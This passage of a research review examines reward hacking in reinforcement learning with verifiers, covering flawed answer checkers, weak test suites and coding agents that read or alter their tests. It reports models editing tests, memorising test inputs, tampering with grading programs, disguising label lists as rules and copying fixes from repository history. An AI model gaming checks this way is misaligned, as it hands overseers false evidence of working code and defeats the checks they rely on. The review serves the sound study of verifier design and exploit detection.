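Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6 percent of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2 percent. Training with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random therefore did little damage, while training with one that accepted only wrong answers containing the word "python" left both models far worse than when they started. The patterns were the same in repeat runs with three random seeds and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. "Delay" understates one result, though, because OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind after training with a verifier that rejected half its correct answers.

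Systematic false negatives did less harm because a policy can avoid them and still answer correctly. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. The false negatives delayed learning in both models without causing either to collapse.

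False positives for approximate answers caused a plateau because they removed the differences in reward that training depends on. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. The four answers in almost every group then received equal rewards and advantages of zero, so training did little to make the policy more precise. Widening the tolerance tenfold, from 10 to 100 percent, lowered the final score by only two to four points.

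Making the tolerance one-sided had a larger effect. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted interval and placed it entirely above or entirely below the right answer. This verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, so its false-positive rate starts lower. The rate still rose close to 100 percent, and the models, especially OLMo3-7B, ended up worse than with the full interval.

The likely reason is that a one-sided interval rewards a consistent bias. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. A policy that makes small random errors does best when its answers center on 100, which leaves the most room for error on either side. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, about half of those errors fall below 100 and get no reward, while a policy whose answers center on 105 nearly always gets the reward. Egashira and colleagues similarly suggest that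 the one-sided signal pushes the model to over- or underestimate.

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fared worse than the base models. It collapsed under every two-sided tolerance Egashira and colleagues tried except the narrowest, 0.01 percent. They think this is because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those answers provided little incentive to improve.

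### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Both words earned full reward whenever they appeared, and a model could in principle have added either to an otherwise normal solution. With "Certainly", the models did roughly that, opening with the word and then mostly working through the sum correctly. With "python", they began to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output block, with an arbitrary number as the answer. Training had reinforced whatever usually came with each word, which for "python" was a bad way to do arithmetic.

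Even so, "Certainly" made the models less reliable. The Qwen3-1.7B model trained with it solved 64.3 percent of problems on one attempt, but 90 percent at least once in 16 attempts, close to the clean model's 91 percent. It could still find the right answer, but training no longer gave it much incentive to do so every time. The "python" model solved only 4 percent of problems even with 16 attempts.

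Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with **conditional advantage**, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing a trigger:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage of response y under the true reward. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same problem, and negative if they tend to be worse.

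For example, suppose a policy answers two problems four times each and gets two answers right on the easier problem and one on the harder. Correct and wrong answers have advantages of +1 and −1 on the easier problem, and +1.73 and −0.58 on the harder one. If a phrase appears in one correct answer to each problem and in one wrong answer to the harder problem, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or 0.72.

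To test whether this number explains the outcome, the researchers used trigrams, sequences of three tokens, as triggers. They sampled 10,240 responses from OLMo3-7B before training and kept the 149 purely alphabetic trigrams that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. Of these, 30 had a positive conditional advantage and 119 a negative one. They then trained a separate model for each of the 30, and for a random quarter of the 119, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the chosen trigram. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

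| Trigram | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first, because the policy learned to use them as it learned to solve the problems. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on the trigger's initial frequency. "Reason step by" was common enough to become dominant, and the model eventually repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" became rarer during training, and the model reached nearly the same score as with a clean verifier.

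Egashira and colleagues attribute the decline of "let me verify" to the true reward not reinforcing it. That can't fully explain the decline, because the flawed verifier still rewarded the phrase every time it appeared. The growth condition from the previous section completes the explanation, since it allows an accepted error to become less frequent if leakage is negative. A negative conditional advantage is a sign of negative leakage, and a higher starting frequency strengthens the hack bias, which can overcome negative leakage.

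This kind of explanation has some support beyond these runs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also tested the Price equation on language models trained with GRPO, and its estimates closely tracked how common the traits became.

The four runs above don't fit Gupta and Joshi's claim that the damage follows the product of conditional advantage and frequency. The product is closest to zero for "let me verify", which did no harm. "Add the first" has a product of similar size, but its run scored about 17 points lower. The product for "reason step by" is only half the size of that for "to the result", yet "reason step by" destroyed the model's performance. The sign of the conditional advantage and the starting frequency need to be considered separately.

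The experiment also tested only trigrams that already appeared in at least one response in twenty, so the results give little evidence about an exploit that the policy produces once in ten thousand attempts. Each trigram had one run, and 18 runs hit a time limit before reaching their planned 300 steps. Calculating conditional advantage also requires knowing which answers are truly correct, though only for a sample of responses from the untrained model.

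### Occasional use of a perfect verifier

A developer with a perfect but expensive verifier might use it for only some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this by alternating between the flawed verifier and a perfect one. For the errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier once every ten steps was enough to turn the plateau into something closer to a delay. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly. They avoided collapse only when the perfect verifier was used every second step.

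In most cases the trigger didn't go away. The models learned to include it in correct solutions, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100 percent. This was fairly harmless, because once the flawed verifier accepts everything, its steps produce zero advantages and the policy learns only from the steps with the perfect verifier. In the "python" runs, the policy had more time to learn a bad method from the flawed verifier before that verifier accepted everything, and the one step in ten with the perfect verifier wasn't enough to correct it.

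### Mistakes that many prompts accept

Conditional advantage describes whether a trigger tends to appear with good or bad answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the number of prompts on which a verifier accepts the same wrong answer, which the false-positive rate also doesn't capture.

They start from an idealised result in which training never changes the mix of accepted answers. Suppose training maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, and reaches the exact optimum. The trained policy π* is then related to the original policy π₀ by

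π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so its probability grows by the same factor before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If a policy starts with 20 percent correct answers, 5 percent accepted errors and 75 percent rejected answers, and the factor is 50, it ends with about 75, 19 and 6 percent. Correct answers still outnumber accepted errors four to one. Training has filtered out rejected answers but left the hacked share at 20 percent.

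Real training takes small gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty. As the previous section showed, one consequence is that the more common of two accepted answers on a single prompt gains on the other. Another, which Li and colleagues focus on, is that changing the probability of a wrong answer on one prompt also changes its probability on others, because all prompts share the same parameters.

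A simplified case shows which way this pushes. Let the verifier accept a fraction V of responses on every prompt, and let the policy give a certain wrong answer with probability h on every prompt. A fraction u of prompts accept this answer. On those prompts the answer's reward is 1 − V above average, and on the others it is V below average. The total push on the answer is therefore proportional to

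h[u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V] = h(u − V)

Shared parameters make the wrong answer more common if u is greater than V, and less common if u is smaller. If the verifier accepts half of all responses (V = 0.5), shared parameters raise the frequency of an answer that passes on 80 percent of prompts (u = 0.8) and lower the frequency of one that passes on 10 percent. V rises during training, so an answer can become more common at first and less common later. The comparison between u and V doesn't include the number of different wrong answers that each prompt accepts, which sets the false-positive rate.

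In a real policy, u must also reflect which prompts the policy tends to give the answer on. Prompts on which it never makes the mistake have no effect. This simplified push is also only part of the total effect. Li and colleagues compared a more detailed version of the push with the exact effect of sharing. The two had the same sign on 70 percent of individual prompts, and the part left out was about as large as the push itself.

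### The multiplication experiment

The experiment used a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The 64 prompts were multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, which is tiny for a language model. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong string. In one setting, every prompt had its own wrong string. In another, all 64 prompts shared the same one, and the remaining settings were in between. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong strings accepted, was about 1 percent in every setting.

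Li and colleagues first taught the policy to be right about 44 percent of the time and to occasionally give the wrong strings that the verifier accepts. They calculated the hacked share for each prompt and averaged the results, which gave 12.8 percent before reinforcement learning. Pooling all accepted responses would have been misleading, because the hacked share would have risen by 5.7 points even if the mix of accepted responses on every prompt had stayed the same. This is because training raises acceptance most on hard prompts, which have the highest hacked shares.

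After 400 steps, the average hacked share was 2.5 percent when each prompt had its own wrong string and 16 percent when all prompts shared one. True accuracy was 97.4 percent with separate strings and 84 percent with a shared string. Across ten runs with a shared string, the final hacked share ranged from 2 to 56 percent, with a median of 11 percent.

To test whether shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer and trained the copies separately. The hacked share no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the same string. When every prompt accepted the same string, the copies still had an accuracy of 95.9 percent.

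The learning rate strongly affected how much training amplified the errors. The next table shows the percentage-point change in hacked share from the start to the end of reinforcement learning.

| Learning rate | Each prompt has its own wrong string | All prompts share one wrong string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

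At every learning rate in the table, sharing led to more hacking. But whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate, even with the same policy and verifier, so knowing the verifier was not enough to predict the outcome. Sampled GRPO with groups of eight gave similar results, with hacking rising 62 points for the fully shared string at a learning rate of 0.001.

Li and colleagues also varied the false-positive rate, from about 1 to 8 percent, while varying the number of prompts that shared each wrong string eightfold. Sharing explained 43 percent of the variance in how much the odds of an accepted error against a correct answer changed during training, and the false-positive rate explained 12 percent. This comparison probably understates how much the rate matters in practice, because Li and colleagues held constant the policy's initial probability of giving any accepted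 wrong answer. An ordinary verifier that accepts more wrong strings usually accepts more errors from the start.

### Two repairs of the same size

The difference matters when deciding which flaws in a verifier to fix. Li and colleagues built a verifier that accepted two wrong strings per prompt, one common to all 64 prompts and one specific to each. One repair removed the common string, and another removed all the specific ones. Each eliminated 64 accepted errors, so the two repairs would score the same in an audit that counts errors.

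At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the common string led to a true accuracy of 98.7 percent, and removing the specific ones led to 90.9 percent. At 0.003, the gap grew to 38 points, with a standard error of 9. The verifier's reward ended at 0.973 or higher in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt had a gap of only 6 points, which leaves about 32 of the 38 points to be explained by sharing parameters across prompts.

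A KL penalty cannot reliably replace such repairs. It pulls the policy back towards the idealised result, in which the hacked share stays at its starting level. When each prompt had its own wrong string, training without the penalty reduced hacking, but a strong penalty prevented that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

These results help explain the arithmetic experiments. The verifier accepted "python" and "Certainly" on every problem, so both could gain from shared parameters, and conditional advantage helps explain why only one of them ruined the model. The tolerance for approximate answers is harder to classify because the accepted answers differ from problem to problem, but a habit of slight imprecision works on all of them. The multiplication task can't represent this kind of shared habit because the only thing its problems can share is an identical string.

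Li and colleagues suggest that sharing might also explain why some real flaws spread and others don't. The wrong programs that passed the MBPP tests in Zhang's runs were specific to individual exercises, and they did not become more common. But based on the multiplication results, we would expect such errors to decline at modest learning rates, and Zhang found that they stayed roughly steady. Li and colleagues have not measured sharing in those runs or in any full-sized language model.

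### Strategies that work across environments

Developers often train one model in many environments, each with its own tasks and verifier. An exploit that works in only one environment is like a wrong string that only one prompt accepts, while a general strategy for obtaining reward could work in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

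A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests the same conclusion. In it, explicit reasoning about how to get reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough. The rarer the reasoning is at first, the more diverse training must be, and the minimum diversity is roughly a straight line when plotted against initial frequency on log-log axes.

Both support the general idea that training favours behaviour that is rewarded in many settings. They are weaker evidence for the claim about verifiers, because they vary the environments rather than which wrong answers a verifier accepts. Diverse environments could even suppress a narrow exploit while encouraging a broader one.

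## Weak test suites and incomplete checks

Egashira et al. and Li et al. deliberately added errors to their verifiers. The verifiers that developers train with also have unintended errors, and researchers have studied those in test suites most closely. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs and accepts it if every output is correct, so a wrong program earns full reward if none of the inputs exposes its mistake.

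### How many tests a wrong program survives

Let d be the probability that a wrong program fails a randomly drawn test. A suite of k independent tests then accepts it with probability

(1 − d)ᵏ

| Chance of failing one test (d) | Accepted by 3 tests | Accepted by 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34.3% | practically never |
| 0.02 | 94.1% | 13.3% |

A hundred tests catch practically every program that fails 30 percent of the time, but more than one in eight programs that fail 2 percent of the time still pass them all. Getting that share below 1 percent would take 228 tests.

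The average d of many wrong programs is a poor guide to how many of them will pass a test suite. If half of all wrong programs have a d of 0.3 and the other half 0.02, the average is 0.16, and a program with that d would almost never pass a hundred tests. Yet 6.6 percent of the mixture passes, all of them programs with a d of 0.02. As a suite grows, the wrong programs that still pass behave more and more like correct ones.

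The remaining bugs often involve edge cases. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks. The task is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorts them but then converts the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passes the original tests because the elements happen to come out in order anyway. But if both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8 in standard Python.

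The value of d also depends on where the tests come from. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately. On a random tree with 100,000 nodes, this takes about a million steps because random trees are shallow. On a single long chain of the same size, it takes about five billion, and the program exceeds its time limit. A random generator almost never produces a chain, so d is close to zero and the program would pass thousands of random tests.

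### Tests that resemble one another

Real tests are rarely independent, because they often come from the same generator or are small variations on the same few inputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, approximate the effect with a formula from statistics. If the results of k tests have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

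independent tests. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred tests are worth about nine, and no number of tests is worth more than ten. The hundred tests in the table would then accept 3.8 percent of the programs with a d of 0.3, and 83 percent of those with a d of 0.02. When Ma and colleagues ran random tests on known wrong programs for contest problems, the share they caught did level off below 100 percent.

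A small set of well-chosen tests can judge solutions more accurately than a larger set of similar ones. CodeContests, a large set of programming-contest problems, got most of its tests by randomly altering existing inputs. *CodeContests+* (2025) replaced these with tests from generator programs, which a language model wrote to target likely mistakes and special cases. The number of problems whose tests correctly classified at least 90 percent of right submissions and 90 percent of wrong ones rose by over 80 percent, even though the average number of tests per problem fell from about 100 to 25. Greater variety explains only part of this gain, because a third of the old generated tests were invalid.

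The new tests still missed many errors. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, found about 6,000 submissions that the CodeContests+ tests misjudged. They argue that extra tests need to target the weaknesses of a particular program. For example, some programs compare strings by a numerical fingerprint and fail only when two different strings have the same one. Random strings almost never have matching fingerprints, but an attacker who reads the program can construct a pair that does.

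In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found the CodeContests+ tests too similar. They wrote new tests to make nearly correct programs fail, then chose a varied subset by grouping tests that caught the same programs. Qwen3-32B scored 67.8 percent on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench after training with these tests, compared with 65.4 percent after training with the CodeContests+ tests.

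Tests written by a language model may also miss the mistakes of a similar model being trained, because a case overlooked in writing a program may also be overlooked in writing the tests. Ma and colleagues found that models' programs easily passed the models' own tests, and that models' mistakes are much more alike than people's.

### How many accepted programs are wrong

Early measurements come from benchmarks that researchers later extended. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports manual checks of one accepted program for each of 50 problems per dataset. The accepted program was wrong for 30 percent of the problems in HumanEval and 62 percent in an early version of CodeContests. Adding tests and dropping poorly tested problems reduced the CodeContests figure to 4 percent, though another 42 percent of the programs were correct but too slow. The paper calls these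 figures false-positive rates, but they are hacked shares, meaning the percentage of accepted programs that are wrong. They are high partly because the model had up to a million attempts per problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues created HumanEval+ by extending HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764.1. The largest drop in pass rate among 26 models ranged from 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts each model had. The same project's MBPP+ has about 105 tests per task, compared with three in the original MBPP. Zhang found that 15.30 percent of passing programs fail these further tests, or 13.71 percent after excluding faults in the tests themselves. All of these failures came from about a third of the tasks.

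The share of accepted programs that are wrong (the hacked share) rises steeply with problem difficulty. The HardTests paper (He et al.) compared TACO, a dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly, with the HardTests dataset, which adds inputs from generator programs and inputs meant to break flawed solutions. It used official tests or the contest sites' own judges to determine which programs were correct. The table gives the hacked share for two models.

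| Difficulty | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TACO | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HardTests | GPT-4o, TACO | GPT-4o, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 3.6% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 29.2% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| 4 and above | 82.2% | 44.1% | 36.7% | 17.6% |

The hacked-share formula predicts this pattern when the honest pass rate falls. On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the rewards TACO's tests would give the smaller model would be for wrong programs.

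He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with each set of tests on the same problems. Its score on 105 LiveCodeBench problems fell from 38.5 to 37.0 percent with TACO and rose to 39.4 percent with HardTests. These differences are small, and TACO's tests also reject more correct programs, so false positives may not fully explain them. LiveCodeBench's tests also accept some incorrect programs. When Ma and colleagues submitted programs that had passed them to the LeetCode website, 20 percent of those for medium problems and 40 percent of those for hard problems failed.

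The newest measurement covers SWE-Gym, a training set of bug reports from open-source software, each with hidden tests from the original fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined 1,854 different patches by Qwen3.5-9B that passed these tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed it breaking something that had worked before. By this standard, 26.1 percent were wrong. One of them ignored an option that the function was supposed to support.

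The true share could be higher, because the rule misses incomplete fixes and another 37.3 percent of the patches remained undetermined. It could also be lower, because one human reviewer agreed that the patch was wrong in only 10 of 15 sampled cases, and the other in 12. The model that made these errors was trying to fix the bug. An attacker looking for loopholes can find more, as in Rajan's audit.

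Unlike in the contest problems, the hacked share was between 19 and 36 percent at every level of difficulty. Some patches were wrong even when all eight of the model's attempts at a task passed. A group in which every attempt passes has no effect on training, so a false positive affects training only if the verifier rejects another attempt at the same task.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also turned their scripts into new tests for 143 of 512 training tasks. In runs that trained without these tests, the tests would have rejected about 19 percent of the accepted patches on those tasks throughout the 80 steps. Accepted errors therefore did not become more common, as in Zhang's runs on MBPP. Training with the new tests barely changed the policy, which passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs compared. The new tests caught only about a quarter of the false positives, so these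 results are weak evidence of what a much better suite would do.

### A checker that tests only the labels

Adding tests doesn't help if they all check the wrong property. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that accepts printed text as evidence of correctness and so can reward a program that never implements the requested function. If the correct output is "YES" in every test for a problem, a program that always prints "YES" passes all of them. The AlphaCode team removed such problems from its evaluation sets.

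In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of flaw both in finished models and during training. Each task describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". It writes the rule in a formal logic language, and the verifier checks whether the rule gives every train in the task the right label.

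This verifier also accepts a plain list of the eastbound trains. The list labels every train in the prompt correctly but contains no rule for classifying other trains. Some models wrote the list openly, while others disguised it as a rule: a train is eastbound if it contains car 0_1, or car 1_1, and so on. Adding more trains to the prompt wouldn't expose either version, because the model could add them to its list. This corresponds to d = 0 in the earlier formula.

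Helff and colleagues detected the trick by renaming the trains and cars without changing their properties. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The table shows the number of shortcuts per 250 tasks at each level of difficulty.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
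|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano solved only 3 percent of the hard tasks properly, so about 96 percent of its accepted answers there were shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models used no shortcuts at any level. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but the evidence from finished models is mixed. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR used no shortcuts either. Comparing OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 32B is more informative because the newer model was trained with RLVR for longer, but it still used the shortcut on only 13 of 1,000 tasks.

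A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, for about 500 steps. One copy received its reward from the original verifier and the other from the verifier with renamed trains. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

During training with the original verifier, scores from the original and stricter verifiers rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept climbing while the stricter verifier's score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. During training with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed close to zero.

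The shortcut became visible in the average reward at step 250, so the model must have discovered it earlier. The stricter score never fell, just as in the arithmetic runs that reached a plateau. The experiment reports only one run for each verifier, so other runs might diverge earlier or later.

The stricter check removed the incentive to write lists, but a gap near zero between the two verifiers' scores doesn't rule out other exploits, because an answer that fooled both verifiers would raise both scores equally. The list was also an especially easy exploit to reinforce, because the same trick works on every task. Errors of this kind spread through shared parameters in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues.

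### Right answers and valid proofs that miss the task

A checker that compares only final answers can reward bad reasoning. For example, a student might cross out the two sixes in 16/64 and get 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. If the goal is valid reasoning, comparing answers more accurately cannot remove these false positives.

Whether such a method spreads depends on how often it works. Crossing out digits gives the right answer for very few fractions, so it would earn little reward on a varied set of problems. Guessing on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time, and on hard questions the policy may have no better method.

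Checking the reasoning itself introduces other errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model, a network that scores individual reasoning steps. Rephrasing the policy's responses eliminated 43 percent of its gain in reward, which suggests that much of the reward was for style.

Formal proof checkers avoid this problem because they verify every step. Lean, a widely used proof language, has a small core program that accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. But someone first has to translate the problem into that statement, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful. Suppose a problem concerns numbers between 1 and 2, but the formal version mistakenly requires them to be below 1 and above 2. No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a proof that only derives the contradiction, even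 though it doesn't solve the original problem.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, 398 of which the auditors proved mechanically. Some flaws made tasks trivial, and others made them impossible. A policy trained on such tasks could learn to look for contradictory assumptions before attempting the mathematics, which would earn reward wherever the formal translation contained them.

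### Why answer checkers mostly reject correct answers

A test suite accepts a program unless a test fails, whereas a rule-based answer checker rejects an answer unless it matches the reference answer. One half can be written as 1/2, 0.5, 50% or a LaTeX fraction, and a checker without a rule for one of these forms will reject a correct answer written that way. A wrong answer passes only if the rules treat two different values as equal, which happens much less often.

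The rates Gupta and Joshi collected fit this explanation. On mathematics, at least 99 percent of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, they accepted only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. In another study, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

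A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of equivalent answers. One checker also produced systematic false positives, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of 0.01 percent would have this effect. A policy could exploit this flaw only on problems with large answers, and only by getting very close to the correct one.

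False negatives can make an exploit more influential in training because fewer correct answers are rewarded. Suppose a policy answers correctly 20 percent of the time and the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers. Wrong answers make up 3.8 percent of rewarded answers if the checker accepts every correct answer, and 10.3 percent if it accepts only 35 percent of them.

Test suites also produce false negatives. In the original CodeContests, the tests for more than 4,000 problems rejected at least nine in ten correct programs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 55 percent of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged had a test that rejected valid fixes, often because it required something that wasn't in the bug report. One task required a second feature that the report didn't include. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 made the requested change and earned no reward. The only attempt that earned a reward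 went beyond the request.

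## Tests the model can see or change

A weak test suite rewards a wrong program only if the tests happen to miss the mistake. A policy with access to the tests may be able to read them, infer what will pass from feedback or from files in its workspace, or change the code that scores it. Such access can turn an occasional false positive into an exploit that earns full reward on every task.

### How access raises the reward

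Suppose a policy solves a hard programming task in 5 percent of its rollouts. If it can read the tests, it can instead write a program that recognises each tested input and returns the expected output. This raises its expected reward from 0.05 to 1, however many visible tests there are. Each task needs a different program because the answers differ, but the strategy of copying answers works on any task with visible tests.

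Hidden tests can leak through feedback. Suppose a function must answer yes or no on ten inputs, and the policy knows the inputs but not the answers. One submission reveals all ten answers if the verifier reports the result for each input, but blind guessing could take up to 1,024 submissions if it reports only whether every answer was right. Files can reveal even more, for example when a repository still contains a later version with the bug fixed.

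A policy that can alter the grader can pass without solving the task, by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. The same few lines work on every task, so by Li and colleagues' reasoning, shared parameters favour this exploit until the verifier accepts everything.

An audit can easily miss this flaw if it only runs wrong programs through the original tests. The tests may reject them all, which gives a false-positive rate of zero, but that rate doesn't cover rollouts that replace the tests.

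### Visible tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often finished models exploit tests they can read and edit. It alters two coding benchmarks so that the tests contradict the task description. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might require 7 not to be prime. In the other, two tests contradict each other. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any program that passes must have violated the description.

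GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks based on real software repositories when one value in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 percent of short contest problems with one wrong value. Models edited the tests, recognised particular test inputs, redefined what counts as equal, or kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could give different answers. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

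Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and prevented edits, but left other ways of cheating available. Feedback had a smaller effect than restricting access to the tests. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on repository tasks with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 percent, and the pass rate on solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

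Prompt wording made a much larger difference on the contest problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. A stricter prompt during training could therefore also delay when a model discovers an exploit.

Newer models sometimes cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a hacking rate of 37.5 percent on impossible coding problems, lower than that of any previous model. With a prompt against hacking, the rate was 20 percent.

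All these rates come from finished models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) turned the idea into a training environment with 103 contest problems and incorrect tests. Correct programs can't pass these tests, so every passing program, including the first, is a hack. The prompt also hints at the available exploits. This setup produces a model that hacks efficiently, but it can't show how long a model would take to find a flaw without hints if honest answers also earned reward.

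Visible tests can be correct and still leave much of a task unchecked. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave fully trained coding agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, for example in a database query that joins two tables and groups the result. The researchers subtracted the hidden-test pass rate from the visible-test pass rate.

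Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every project. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and applies that figure to the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds. The relationship is loose, with an R² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

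One likely reason is that the number of visible tests hardly changes with project size. The smallest projects average 53 tests for 5,100 lines and the largest 54 for 45,600, so tests per thousand lines fall from about ten to about one. Interactions between features also multiply faster than the features, since ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

The gap measures all the errors that the tests accept, and only some of these are exploits, so Zhao and colleagues' use of "reward hacking" for the whole gap is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails also produces a gap, and less capable models had larger gaps.

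Visible tests can also help a model do the task properly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher when they could see tests from earlier requests in the same project. Those tests checked that existing features still worked and revealed names and conventions that later code had to follow. Hiding tests therefore removes some exploits but can make it harder for a model to earn reward honestly.

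### Answers left in the environment

Developers who build training tasks from real bug fixes, as in SWE-Gym, restore each repository to its state before the fix. If the later history is still in the repository, the model can look up the fix.

In early training experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved fixes from the project's history or recovered the missing code from other copies in the environment. The developers then removed the extra copies and the history that revealed the fixes. *Maco-RL* does not give the training step at which the behaviour appeared.

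A copied fix may be correct code, so better tests would not reject it. Accepting it is a false positive only if the aim is to teach the model to repair bugs itself.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports how often these behaviours occurred on training tasks and how often the resulting patches passed. The developers had already removed later commits from the repositories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it.

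| Behaviour of Qwen-Turbo | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix externally | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with expected test results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |

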